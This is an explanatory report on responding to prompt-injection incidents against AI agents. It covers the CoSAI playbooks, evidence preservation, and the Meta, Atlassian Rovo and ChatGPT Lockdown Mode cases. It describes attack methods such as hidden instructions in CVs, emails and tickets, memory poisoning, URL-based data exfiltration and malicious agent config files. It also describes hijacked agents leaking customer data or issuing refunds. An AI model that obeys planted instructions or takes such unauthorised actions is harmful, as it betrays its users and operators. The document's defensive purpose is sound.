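# Emergency response to live prompt-injection attacks on AI systems

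## What a live prompt-injection incident is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a system that reads text and continues it. The attacker writes text that the model will read and that makes the system follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator (the organisation that runs it). When the system can only answer questions, the damage is a bad answer or a disclosed secret. Many current systems are agents, which use tools to send email, edit files, run code and make purchases. An attacker who successfully injects instructions into an agent can make it do any of those things in the user's name.

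Incident response starts once hostile text is reaching a running system. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, and an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or a security policy. A prompt-injection incident stays live as long as the attacker's text can influence the system. That may be long after the attacker has gone, because some systems save text and read it back weeks later.

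### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Suppose a recruiting tool uses a model to score job applications. The developer writes an instruction to score each CV against the job's requirements, and the software attaches the CV. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a likely next token from everything that came before. If a candidate has hidden a line in the CV instructing the model to approve the application, the model uses that line in its computation along with the developer's instruction.

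The example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model has no equivalent way to receive instructions and other text separately.

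Developers can train a model to favour the operator's instructions over text in a document that looks like an instruction, and they can put markers around outside text. These measures make attacks harder but don't rule them out. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which planted text hijacked an agent built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, about one time in four. That rate is not a guide to current products, but they still process instructions and outside text as a single sequence, which is what makes these attacks possible.

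The CV is a case of indirect injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and plants text in something it will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. For example, a customer might get a shop's support chatbot to disclose discount codes meant for staff. The operator can block a direct attacker's account or network address. In an indirect attack, the account in the logs usually belongs to the victim, so blocking it stops the victim's work but leaves the planted text in place for the next reader.

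### The parts of a system that responders can act on

Syed and colleagues define an agent as a system that takes a goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, carries them out with tools, observes the results and revises its plan. People check on it far less often than it acts, so a hijacked agent may take many steps before anybody notices. Several other components surround the model, and responders can change something in each one.

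| Part | What it does | What responders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Receives requests from a chat page or another program | Block an account or cap its requests |
| Input filter | Inspects text before the model acts on it | Add a rule or make the filter stricter |
| Model | Writes the answers and chooses which tools to use | Change its standing instructions or switch to another version |
| Retrieved documents | Supply outside text, such as web pages, emails and files | Remove the hostile document or cut off its source |
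| Tools | Carry out actions in other systems | Disable them or require a person's approval |
| Credentials | Let the tools into those other systems | Revoke and replace them |
| Memory | Keeps text from one session for later ones | Inspect it, delete records or restore an earlier copy |

Some of these controls work before anyone understands the attack. If responders disable the email tool, the agent can't send mail through it, however the attacker phrased the injection. A new filter rule helps only against text it recognises, and David C warns that an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. However, disabling a tool removes it for every user, including those the attack didn't affect.

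Stolen credentials need separate attention because switching off the agent's tool doesn't disable them. An attacker who has copied an access key can use it from any computer until someone revokes it.

### Conversation, memory and document index

The current conversation is the text the model receives during a session. It consists of the operator's standing instructions, the messages so far, and any documents and tool results the software has added. When the session ends, the system stops supplying this text, so an injection that existed only there ends too.

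Agent memory is text that a system saves in one session and reads back in later ones. It can hold a user's preferences, details of past projects, or rules such as a request to always cite sources. Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, can view its list of saved facts and delete entries, according to Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026). Memory poisoning means inserting a false fact or a hostile instruction into that memory. The assistant then treats the entry as the user's own wish.

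A document index is a searchable store of files. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds the passages in the index closest to a user's question and adds them to what the model reads. Unlike a Copilot-style memory store, which belongs to one user, an index often serves a whole organisation, so a single hostile document in it can reach everyone who asks a related question. Clearing a user's memory does not remove that document from the index.

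A hypothetical case in Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) shows why responders have to keep these stores apart. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it but takes no immediate action. Days later, in an unrelated conversation, a message from the user triggers the instructions. The assistant writes the attacker's text into memory, and from then on the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. An investigator who examined only the second conversation would find the memory change but no sign of the attacker. Copilot therefore records memory updates in the organisation's audit logs, and Microsoft wants investigators to be able to trace each memory to the content it came from, using a record of origin that security teams call provenance.

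### Containment, eradication and recovery

An attack that OpenAI staged against its own product illustrates the stages of response. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about a web browser with a built-in agent. The company trained a model to search for injections that work on the agent, and in one demonstration this automated attacker put a hostile email in a user's inbox. The user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent found the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

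Containment keeps an incident from spreading or doing further harm. Here the operator might pause the agent or stop it from sending mail, without yet knowing which message caused the trouble. Eradication removes the cause, which includes the hostile email, copies of it in other inboxes, and any record the agent saved after reading it. Recovery returns the system to normal service after a check that it is clean. Somebody writes to the chief executive, engineers confirm that the agent now ignores the email, and the operator lets it send mail again.

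Nelson and colleagues set out these stages for computer security in general, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts them to AI systems. The eradication stage fits AI systems imperfectly. Responders to an ordinary break-in expect to find and repair the flaw the intruder used. After a prompt injection, they can delete the planted text and narrow the route it came by, but the model will still have the same weakness when the next hostile email arrives. Some containment measures may therefore have to stay in place. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding how long a measure should last when choosing it, and give as examples an emergency workaround for a few hours, a temporary one for two weeks, and a permanent solution.

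Responding quickly can also limit what responders learn about an attack. They sometimes divert the attacker into a sealed-off environment and watch to collect evidence. Nelson and colleagues advise them to consult the legal department first, since an attacker who still has access may use the delay to reach other systems.

### Blocked attempts, unauthorised actions and data leaks

An alert about prompt injection may mean that a filter did its job, or that customer records are on a stranger's server.

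In a blocked attempt, hostile text reaches the system but the system does not act on it, so there is nothing to undo. Responders keep the text, look for the same source elsewhere, and check whether the text also reached a system with weaker protection. The attempt may be one of a series. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. A single blocked message will often remain an event, as Nelson and colleagues define the word, but a persistent series may be an imminent threat and therefore an incident.

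An unauthorised action is one the agent took that neither its operator nor its user wanted, such as sending the resignation letter, paying a bill or deleting a file. Saving a poisoned memory also counts, even if no one has seen any effect yet. Responders have to stop further unauthorised actions, find out from the logs how many the agent has already taken, and reverse those they can.

A confirmed data leak is different because nobody can reverse it. Once evidence shows that information reached someone with no right to it, responders turn to identifying the people affected, replacing exposed passwords and keys, and giving the notices the law requires. All 50 US states have breach-notification laws, and in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation sets strict deadlines for reporting personal data breaches. The Coalition for Secure AI advises bringing in lawyers to determine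 which rules apply. A single act can be both an unauthorised action and a data leak, as when an agent forwards a user's tax documents to an attacker.

Severity depends on the harm done or likely to follow, and only loosely on the attack technique. Guidance from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man tells responders to classify the incident first, with separate categories for data exposure, prompt injection and tool abuse, and then to set its severity by assessing its impact. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effect on its data and functions, how far the attack has progressed, and how recoverable the damage is.

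Syed and colleagues offer a four-level scale for the deployments themselves:

- Critical, where failure does irreversible harm, as in healthcare or critical infrastructure.
- High, where harm is significant but recoverable, as in managing financial accounts or releasing software.
- Moderate, where consequences are limited, as in scheduling.
- Low, where people can easily verify the output, as with drafts that a person reviews.

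These levels describe a system before an incident, so they cannot alone determine how severe the incident is. A blocked attempt on a hospital's agent may be less urgent than a confirmed leak from a scheduling assistant.

### Why response matters where prevention is good

In December 2025, David C wrote for the NCSC that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. He therefore advised limiting what a successful attack can do, logging enough to notice one, and reconsidering the use of a language model where the remaining risk is too high. Two weeks later, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Google's security team took a similar view in April 2026. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that the indirect form is not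 the kind of problem one solves and moves on from.

Opinions differ more on how reassuring partial prevention should be. OpenAI expects quick cycles of finding attacks and training against them to keep lowering the real-world risk. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objects to the common practice of defending measures on the grounds that they work 99% of the time, and points out that no database would be safe if protection against SQL injection were only that good. His argument against relying on a filter seems right. It is also a reason to prepare a response, because a filter that stops 99% of 10,000 hostile emails still lets 100 through.

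Planted instructions already appear on the public web, though many are not dangerous. Google researchers searched stored copies of web pages for known injection patterns and, according to SecurityWeek, found pranks, attempts to turn AI agents away and search-engine manipulation as well as malicious attacks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, though this figure counts planted text rather than successful attacks. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

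Memory poisoning by hostile attackers is rarer still. In November 2026 David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using it broadly and that most examples came from security researchers. Milder attempts are easy to find. Over 60 days Microsoft identified 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make assistants remember a business as a trusted source. They were typically placed behind a button offering to summarise a page. All came from real companies promoting themselves, and the prompts' effect varied by assistant and over time.

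The commonly cited high success rates come from experiments. MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary queries to plant false records in an AI agent's memory, planted them more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal more than 70% of the time. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports these results and a later paper's caution that the conditions were idealised.

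Criminals have, however, used something similar to memory, the instruction and configuration files that coding agents read when they start work. A responder who searches only the agent's memory store will miss these files. In October 2026 TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* described one on a real customer's machine, with instructions for the agent to install malware and send out login tokens. The security firm that found it stopped the attack before it did serious damage. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reported that malware spread through software packages in May and June 2026 also exploited coding assistants' configuration files, which gave it a chance to keep running.

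## The order of response in the CoSAI framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of OASIS, which publishes open technical standards. Its incident response framework, dated 27 October 2025, combines general advice with six sample playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures for particular kinds of attack. One covers prompt injection and another poisoned memory.

Under the CoSAI framework, responders first confirm that they have a security incident and identify which components, users and data it affects. They copy the evidence, contain the attack and remove its cause, then try to reproduce the attack to test the repair. They then restore the service in phases, with extra monitoring, and review the incident within one to two weeks.

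CoSAI lists four types of measures for the first minutes of a response: emergency prompt filters, rate limits and other access restrictions, isolation of the affected component, and blocks on users or network addresses. Isolation often works best when the hostile text arrived in an email or a shared file, because responders can disconnect the mailbox or file store and leave the victim's account working.

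The framework also has a list of containment measures for each type of system.

| System | Containment measures |
|---|---|
| Model alone | Check inputs, filter content, lower the temperature |
| Model with memory | Reset memory, isolate the session, purge the conversation history |
| Model with a document index (RAG) | Quarantine the data source, check the retrieved passages |
| Agent | Disable tools, require stronger authorisation, reduce permissions to the minimum |
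| Agent with a document index | Combine these measures and secure the interfaces |

These measures affect an injection quite differently. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Lowering it makes the output more predictable, but a model already following an attacker's instruction may follow it more consistently. Resetting memory and purging the history are much stronger, and they also delete the attacker's text. Disabling a tool deletes nothing, so it should usually come early for an agent that can send email or money.

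Somebody also needs the authority to take these steps. In the framework's example, the incident commander consults the legal staff and then decides whether to take a model offline, and an AI engineer carries out the decision. At night or on a weekend, that consultation could take most of the first hour. An operator would do better to decide in advance who may disable what, as CoSAI recommends.

### The prompt-injection playbook

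The procedure begins with a scan of user messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns. If the scan finds nothing, the procedure ends. If it finds an injection, responders work out how the text got in and choose one of three branches:

- If the text was in a user's message, they quarantine the session. They suspend it while a person reviews the prompt history.
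- If it was in a web page or another retrieved document, they re-score the document, which can mean checking it more strictly, moving it down the search ranking or removing the hostile content.
- If it was in the agent's own configuration, they take the agent offline and start a security review.

Whichever branch they choose, responders then alert the security operations centre (the team that monitors an organisation's systems) and record the full details of the incident.

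The branches match the three routes in a study of attacks on ChatGPT that CoSAI summarises. The researchers hid text in a paper to get it a favourable peer review, in a web page to promote a fictional product, and in a custom chatbot's instructions to make it recommend one brand of shoes. The harm in each case was a biased answer. Re-scoring a document is a reasonable response to that, but a poor one when an agent has already sent customer records to a stranger. The document branch has no step for disabling tools, revoking credentials or reversing what the agent did, so responders have to look for those measures elsewhere in the framework.

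The opening scan is another weakness. It looks for known patterns, so it may miss an attack that uses new wording, in which case the procedure ends before anyone has acted. Operators should let responders go straight to the branches when a customer complains or the log shows an odd tool call.

### The memory-injection playbook

CoSAI wrote this playbook for MINJA, the attack that plants false records through ordinary queries. Monitoring software examines new memory entries for a shift in meaning, for duplicates, and for "bridging" text that connects a victim's likely question to the attacker's false conclusion. When an entry looks suspicious, responders take these steps:

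1. They suspend access to the affected part of memory and isolate the current session from users.
2. They alert the AI security team and send it a snapshot of the memory, the trace logs and the queries that the attacker probably used.
3. Analysts compare the entry with earlier, harmless ones to confirm the injection.
4. They delete or relabel the bad records. If the attack changed how the agent plans its work, they also reset or retrain the agent.
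5. They log the incident.

The playbook ends there, without a check that the deletion worked. A second copy of the record may have survived, or the agent may still give the false answer for some other reason. CoSAI's general advice does include penetration tests and attempts to reproduce the attack before a system returns to production, but a responder under pressure is likely to follow only the playbook and skip them.

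The missing step can be simple. Before lifting the quarantine, responders could ask the agent the questions that used to bring up the false record, and check both the records it retrieves and its answers. They should repeat the test, because a single test can't verify a fix in a system whose output varies. For this reason, Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends a watch period after each stage of repair, with criteria for ending it.

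The playbook has two other gaps. Analysis always leads to deletion, with no branch for restoring an entry that turns out to be harmless. The monitoring also covers only new entries, so responders have to search separately for records that an attacker planted before monitoring began.

### Copying the evidence

CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies before starting containment. Purging a conversation deletes the hostile text, and resetting memory deletes the planted record along with any note of when and in which session the system saved it. Without that information, responders will struggle to find the same text in other accounts or work out when the harm began.

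Investigators can't count on recreating the evidence by running the attack again. A model generally doesn't produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input and standing instructions, so in a replay the agent may ignore an email whose instructions it followed an hour earlier. Investigators need the raw output from the time of the attack. They also need the original document, because an attacker who controls a web page can change it or take it down.

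CoSAI's lists of log fields and forensic records cover many kinds of AI incident. For a prompt injection, the useful items are:

- every input and raw output in the session, with the times, the account and the session identifier
- the standing instructions, model version and settings in use at the time
- the hostile document in its original form, and any other documents the system retrieved
- each tool call with its arguments and result, plus the logs of the mail server, database or other system it acted on
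- a copy of the memory store and the document index, with the provenance of each record
- the decisions of any filters, including what they let through
- a record of every containment step, with the time and the name of the person who took it.

CoSAI also lists copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. These copies are useful if somebody may have tampered with the model itself. For a prompt injection, recording the model version is usually enough, because the attack doesn't change the weights and a company that rents its model from a supplier doesn't have them anyway.

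Much of this evidence exists only if the operator chose to keep it. Minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs protect users' privacy, but a post on Microsoft's security blog points out that they also make it harder for investigators to establish what a user saw or what data the model accessed. The post advises operators to settle this conflict before an incident. Microsoft has since published a playbook for reconstructing incidents in Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services. According to TechInformed, it appeared in June 2026, when security teams were already investigating prompt-injection attempts and unexpected data access in those products.

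The logs also need protection from the agent. If the agent can edit them, an injection could make it erase the signs of the attack. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises storing logs centrally and protecting them from unauthorised changes.

A session log copied as evidence still contains the injection, so an AI assistant that an analyst asks to summarise the log will read the injection too. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

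### Whether to contain before investigating

Microsoft's post seems to give the opposite advice to CoSAI's. It recommends containing the attack first and investigating in parallel. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs, apply filters and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related attacks and widen the measures to cover them. Lasting repairs, such as retrained classifiers, come later. Microsoft's formal guidance tests readiness by whether a team can take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause.

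OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free security guidance, ties the speed of response to severity. Its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) gives example targets for a critical incident, which are to contain it in under 15 minutes, remove the cause in under four hours and restore service in under eight. OWASP recommends taking AI systems offline or cutting their connections in severe cases, and less disruptive measures in minor ones. The guide discusses sources of evidence before it turns to containment, but its containment steps don't include copying the evidence first.

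| | Before containment | Time allowed for containment |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Copy the evidence | None given |
| OWASP | Assess the severity | Under 15 minutes in its example for critical incidents |
| Microsoft | No need to find the root cause | One action possible within 60 minutes |

Microsoft wants responders to act before they have a diagnosis, and CoSAI wants them to copy the evidence before they act. These conflict only when copying is slow, because responders can copy evidence without investigating it. Saving one session's log may take seconds, but copying a large document index can take far longer, and an agent that is emailing customer records shouldn't be left running in the meantime.

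A workable rule is to sort the measures by whether they destroy anything. Responders can disable a tool or suspend a session at once, provided that the system keeps the log. They should then make their copies before they reset memory, purge histories or delete documents. This order differs from CoSAI's literal advice but fits its memory playbook, in which responders suspend access, send analysts a snapshot, and delete records last. The document branch of the prompt-injection playbook is riskier because responders may remove the hostile content before anyone has recorded it.

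### The first hour of an invented incident

Suppose a company has an AI support agent that handles a ticket every 30 seconds. It can look up customer accounts, send email and issue refunds, and it saves notes that it reads when handling later tickets. At 9:52 it reads a ticket containing hidden instructions and follows them. It emails three other customers' account details to the sender and saves a note that refunds for this sender need no approval. At 10:00 a monitoring rule detects an email containing another customer's account details.

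| Time | What responders do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The analyst on call opens the session log and reads the ticket and the email. | The alert could be a false alarm. |
| 10:02 | The analyst declares a critical incident, and an incident commander takes charge. | Customer data has left the company. |
| 10:03 | An engineer disables the email and refund tools in every session. | This stops the worst harm and deletes nothing. |
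| 10:05 | The engineer suspends the session, stops the agent from using its notes and blocks the sender. | The false note could affect other tickets, and the sender may try again. |
| 10:08 | The team starts copying the ticket, logs, standing instructions and notes. The commander tells the legal staff about the leak. | Later steps will remove some of this material, and the law may set a deadline for notices. |
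| 10:20 | With the copies complete, the team quarantines the ticket and searches the queue. It finds two similar tickets that the agent hasn't read. | The attacker may have sent more than one. |
| 10:30 | The team adds an emergency filter for the text the tickets share, and caps the number of tickets a new account can submit. | These measures slow further attempts. |
| 10:40 | Analysts trace the false note to the 9:52 session and look for others from the same source. | One session can leave several records. |
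| 10:50 | Staff review the 22 tickets that the agent handled between the attack and 10:03. They find one improper refund and list it for reversal. | The agent had the false note available throughout. |
| 11:00 | The agent returns to drafting replies, which staff check and send. Its tools and notes stay off. | Customers get answers while the investigation continues. |

The copying took 12 minutes. If the team had finished it before disabling anything, the agent would have handled another 24 tickets with its tools working and the false note in memory.

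The prompt-injection playbook alone would not have been enough to handle this incident. The alert came from an outgoing email, and if the ticket's wording was new, the opening scan would have found nothing. The team would also have had trouble choosing a branch, because a support ticket is both a user message and a document that the agent retrieves. Quarantining the session would have left the false note available to other sessions. Re-scoring the ticket would also have left the note available, and the email tool would still have been on. Only the configuration branch takes the agent offline, but nobody had changed the agent's configuration.

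The team had to combine both playbooks with CoSAI's measures for agents. Neither playbook links to the other, although their format allows one procedure to start another. An operator adapting them could add a step that starts the memory playbook whenever a hijacked session has written to memory.

### Thresholds and automation

At 10:30 the team also had to choose numbers that CoSAI doesn't provide: how many tickets a new account may submit, and how closely a ticket must resemble the attack before the filter blocks it. Leaving these out is defensible, since normal traffic for a bank would look like an attack on a small shop, and CoSAI advises operators to calibrate their alerts against a baseline of normal use. But its playbook for poisoned training data does include a starting value, an anomaly threshold of 0.85 stored as a variable. The prompt-injection and memory playbooks have no such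 variables, so a team without a baseline has to guess during the attack.

As a starting point, OWASP gives the example of a system that responds when more than 50 inputs from one network address fail content checks within ten minutes. It automatically quarantines the API key, the credential that a program uses to reach the service, and notifies the person on call. That rule could stop an attacker trying many versions of an injection, but it would have missed the single ticket that did the damage in the invented case. A separate OWASP guide, *Input threats*, recommends choosing the response based on the type of threat, its possible impact and the confidence of the detection. Under that approach, a single email exposing customer records could justify disabling a tool, regardless of how many inputs had failed checks.

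The playbooks also need work before software can run them. In its announcement, the Coalition for Secure AI called them "immediately usable by security operations teams", and people can use them as checklists. Their format, CACAO, is an OASIS standard for security procedures that people or programs can carry out. The framework lists eight types of CACAO playbook and eight types of step. The prompt-injection and memory playbooks both have the type "incident-response" and branch at a "decision" step, but neither type is listed. An example in the *CACAO Layout Extension* branches with a "switch-condition" step instead.

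A further obstacle is that the two playbooks connect steps with a field called "next_step", whereas COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*, the documentation for a tool that runs CACAO procedures, describes a field called "on_completion". CoSAI's training-data playbook also uses "on_completion", so the framework is inconsistent. An automated tool may reject the two playbooks until somebody translates them.

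Renaming the fields would be quick, but the steps in the prompt-injection playbook also lack commands. The step for quarantining a session describes the aim but not how to achieve it in a particular product. The training-data playbook, by contrast, names a program to run and includes an instruction for the person reviewing its results. Engineers have to write the missing commands and test them beforehand, and they should check that the command for suspending a session doesn't also delete its log.

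## Switching off capabilities at Meta, Atlassian and OpenAI

Disabling a tool is a harder decision when customers depend on it. Meta faced that decision in spring 2026, after attackers took over other people's Instagram accounts by using an AI assistant meant for recovering locked accounts.

### How attackers used Meta's assistant

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending AI support to every Facebook and Instagram account and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. A locked-out user could ask it to email a reset link. The software behind the assistant should have checked that the email address belonged to the account. Meta blamed a bug for the failure of this check in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. An attacker could therefore name somebody else's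 account and have the link sent to their own address.

After resetting the password, the attacker could log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. CPO Magazine reported some victims' claims that the assistant had bypassed this protection. But according to Krebs on Security (2026), the attackers themselves said their method failed on accounts with two-factor authentication, so Meta's version is probably right.

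The abuse began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). By then, instructions were spreading on the messaging service Telegram. That weekend, attackers posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. Meta disabled the recovery tool on 31 May.

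The shutdown took less than a day, but attackers had already had more than six weeks to act. An alert whenever a reset link was sent to an address new to the account might have led to an earlier shutdown.

Meta told Maine's attorney general that the incident affected up to 20,225 people. This figure is an upper bound because some people who reset a password may have been the rightful account owners. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents showing that the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts. Attackers got into 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

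### Prompt injection or a missing identity check

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, compared the attack to the tricks criminals use on human support staff and told Krebs on Security that chatbots are just as open to persuasion. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection.

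Meta and Willison have the better argument, because the attackers asked the assistant to do something Meta had built it to do. An ordinary web form with the same bug would also have let the attackers take the accounts.

Removing the capability stops the attack under either description, because software outside the model creates and sends the reset link. Once that software stops accepting the assistant's requests, an attacker can't get a link through the assistant, however they word the prompt.

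The diagnosis matters more when responders want to turn the tool back on. Meta could fix a missing check and promised to do so before relaunching the tool. After a prompt injection, the operator might have to bring the agent back with fewer powers.

### Cancelling links and logins

Disabling the assistant did not invalidate the reset links already in attackers' inboxes, so Meta cancelled every outstanding link that the faulty code had produced. To deal with attackers who had already changed a password and logged in, it also put all potentially affected accounts behind a security checkpoint that required anyone using them to prove their identity again.

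The new proof of identity can't depend on account details that the attacker may have changed. If the attacker has replaced the email address, a new reset link sent there goes to the attacker. Meta told affected users to go through "secure, verified channels" but didn't describe them.

An attacker who takes over one account can also gain access to others connected to it. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, Meta warned that attackers might have reached Facebook and Threads accounts connected to a stolen Instagram account. It had therefore also contacted the owners of affected Facebook and Threads accounts. Responders elsewhere could list every service that accepts the stolen credential and revoke access to each one.

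On 1 June Stone said Meta had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority reported claims that Meta had removed only the visible way into the tool and left the back end reachable.

Those claims remain unconfirmed, and some of the users may have been late to discover an earlier theft. According to Meta's notice, the abuse ended on 31 May. Still, an engineer in a hurry can easily hide a button while the server continues to accept the request behind it. After disabling a tool, an engineer should send the forbidden request directly to the server and confirm that it fails.

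### What Meta left running

Meta shut down only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. Its staff otherwise "agreed to leave all products on", according to the documents that Isaac and Tan saw. Meta left similar recovery procedures running on its other platforms while it reviewed them for the same kind of flaw, at the risk that they had it too.

One reason to avoid a wider shutdown was that thousands of people had just lost their accounts, and turning off all automated support would have removed one of their ways to recover them. Meta says that its automated support agents increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in 2025. This figure is the company's own and predates the March 2026 expansion, so it is only a rough guide to the harm a wider shutdown would have done.

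Users had few other ways to recover their accounts. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a person, and CPO Magazine quoted one who had spent six hours trying. Meta did not mention staff taking over the assistant's recovery work in either its letter or its notice to users. An operator that gives an agent a job like this should keep enough trained people to do it by hand for a few days. Otherwise, switching the agent off will leave the customers who most need help without it.

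### Two routes out of Atlassian Rovo

Rovo, an AI assistant from the software company Atlassian, searches a company's Jira tickets (records of tasks and problems) and Confluence pages (shared documents). Connectors extend it to services such as Slack and Google Workspace. In 2026 two security firms separately found ways to make Rovo send an outsider what it had read. Neither firm reported that these methods had been used against a real organisation.

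Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) is about a link that opened Rovo with the attacker's instructions already filled in. After one click, the assistant followed them with the user's permissions. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July, so customers had nothing to install, and the researcher who had reported it confirmed that the fix worked (The Hacker News, 2026).

The second firm, PromptArmor, hid its instructions in a document. In its report *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads the document and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo gathers tickets and documents, adds their contents to a web address that belongs to the attacker, and opens that address. Any tool that reads web pages can send data out this way, because requesting a page sends its full address to the server, where the attacker can read the data in the log.

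PromptArmor found that this attack still worked when Rovo's web search was turned off, because the tool that opens web addresses stayed on. An administrator who noticed the attack would probably try turning off web search. No other researchers have confirmed PromptArmor's result. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem on 23 May and published on 5 August, after two further messages went unanswered. Three days later, The Hacker News could not establish whether Atlassian had fixed it.

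The name of the web search setting can be misleading. Atlassian describes web search as a way to add public websites to Rovo's sources, which covers only incoming information. Atlassian's documentation doesn't specify whether the setting also applies to web addresses that the assistant composes itself.

Customers were left with less precise controls. They can block Rovo for a particular app, which removes all its AI features there, and some Enterprise customers can also restrict it to certain groups of users. On a site with several Jira apps, however, Rovo's search and chat stay available as long as one of those apps still has Rovo enabled. Varonis recommends disconnecting unused services, preventing Rovo from accessing legal, personnel and financial records, and disabling browsing agents that nobody relies on. These measures are less disruptive than blocking the assistant, though they limit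 people who use it to search across many services.

Blocking Rovo would also not be enough if an attacker had already extracted data. In the link attack, the researcher extracted a private API key from Confluence. The owner of a key stolen that way would also have to revoke it.

### Listing every way out

Varonis warns that blocking one route for data to leave does not eliminate the risk, because attackers look for others, including images, link previews and connectors to other services. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) revealed another, a hidden path to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code.

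Before an attack, an operator can draw up a list like this for its own system:

| Way out | How data can leave | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that opens web addresses | The agent puts data in an address and opens it | Disable the tool |
| Images in answers | The user's browser requests an image from an address that contains data | Stop loading images from outside sites |
| Link previews | Software fetches a link to show what it leads to | Turn previews off |
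| Code environment | A program that the agent runs contacts an outside server | Block the environment's network access |
| Connected services | The agent writes data somewhere the attacker can read it | Disconnect the service or make it read-only |
| Webhooks (automatic messages between programs) | The agent triggers a message that carries data | Suspend the webhook |

The list should come from engineers who know which components can send network requests, since a settings page may combine several under one name or leave some out. Allowing requests only to approved sites is less disruptive than blocking all requests, but Varonis points out that data can also leave through trusted sites.

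Each entry needs a test. An engineer can turn the restriction on, ask the agent to open an address on a server the company controls, and then check that server's log. The chat window is poor evidence of whether the restriction works. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user who reopened the conversation saw suggested ticket updates but no sign of the theft.

### Lockdown Mode as a prepared restricted state

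OpenAI has built a restricted state into ChatGPT that closes many of these exits at once. It first offered Lockdown Mode to organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode has these effects:

- Browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.
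- Responses do not include images.
- Deep Research, which compiles reports from many sources, and Agent Mode, which carries out tasks for the user, are off.
- Code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, cannot use the network.
- Live connections to outside apps and file downloads are off, though an organisation's administrators can allow particular apps and particular actions within them.

Ordinary software enforces Lockdown Mode's limits, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. The mode blocks routes for stealing data but cannot stop injections, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* notes. A hostile document can still influence what ChatGPT writes, so a user who suspects an injection should also distrust the answer.

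The security firm Check Point later found a way around it. ChatGPT can preview web pages inside a conversation, and OpenAI had confined these previews to a sandbox that limits their access to anything outside it. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, content in a preview could open a pop-up window that escaped those limits. An attacker could have used the window to steal data or show the user a fake login page.

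OpenAI fixed the flaw with additional safeguards on its own servers. The flaw was in the software that displays ChatGPT's answers and did not involve the model's tools. Operators therefore have to include the chat page when they list the ways data can leave the system, and they should repeat their tests whenever the page gains a new way to display content.

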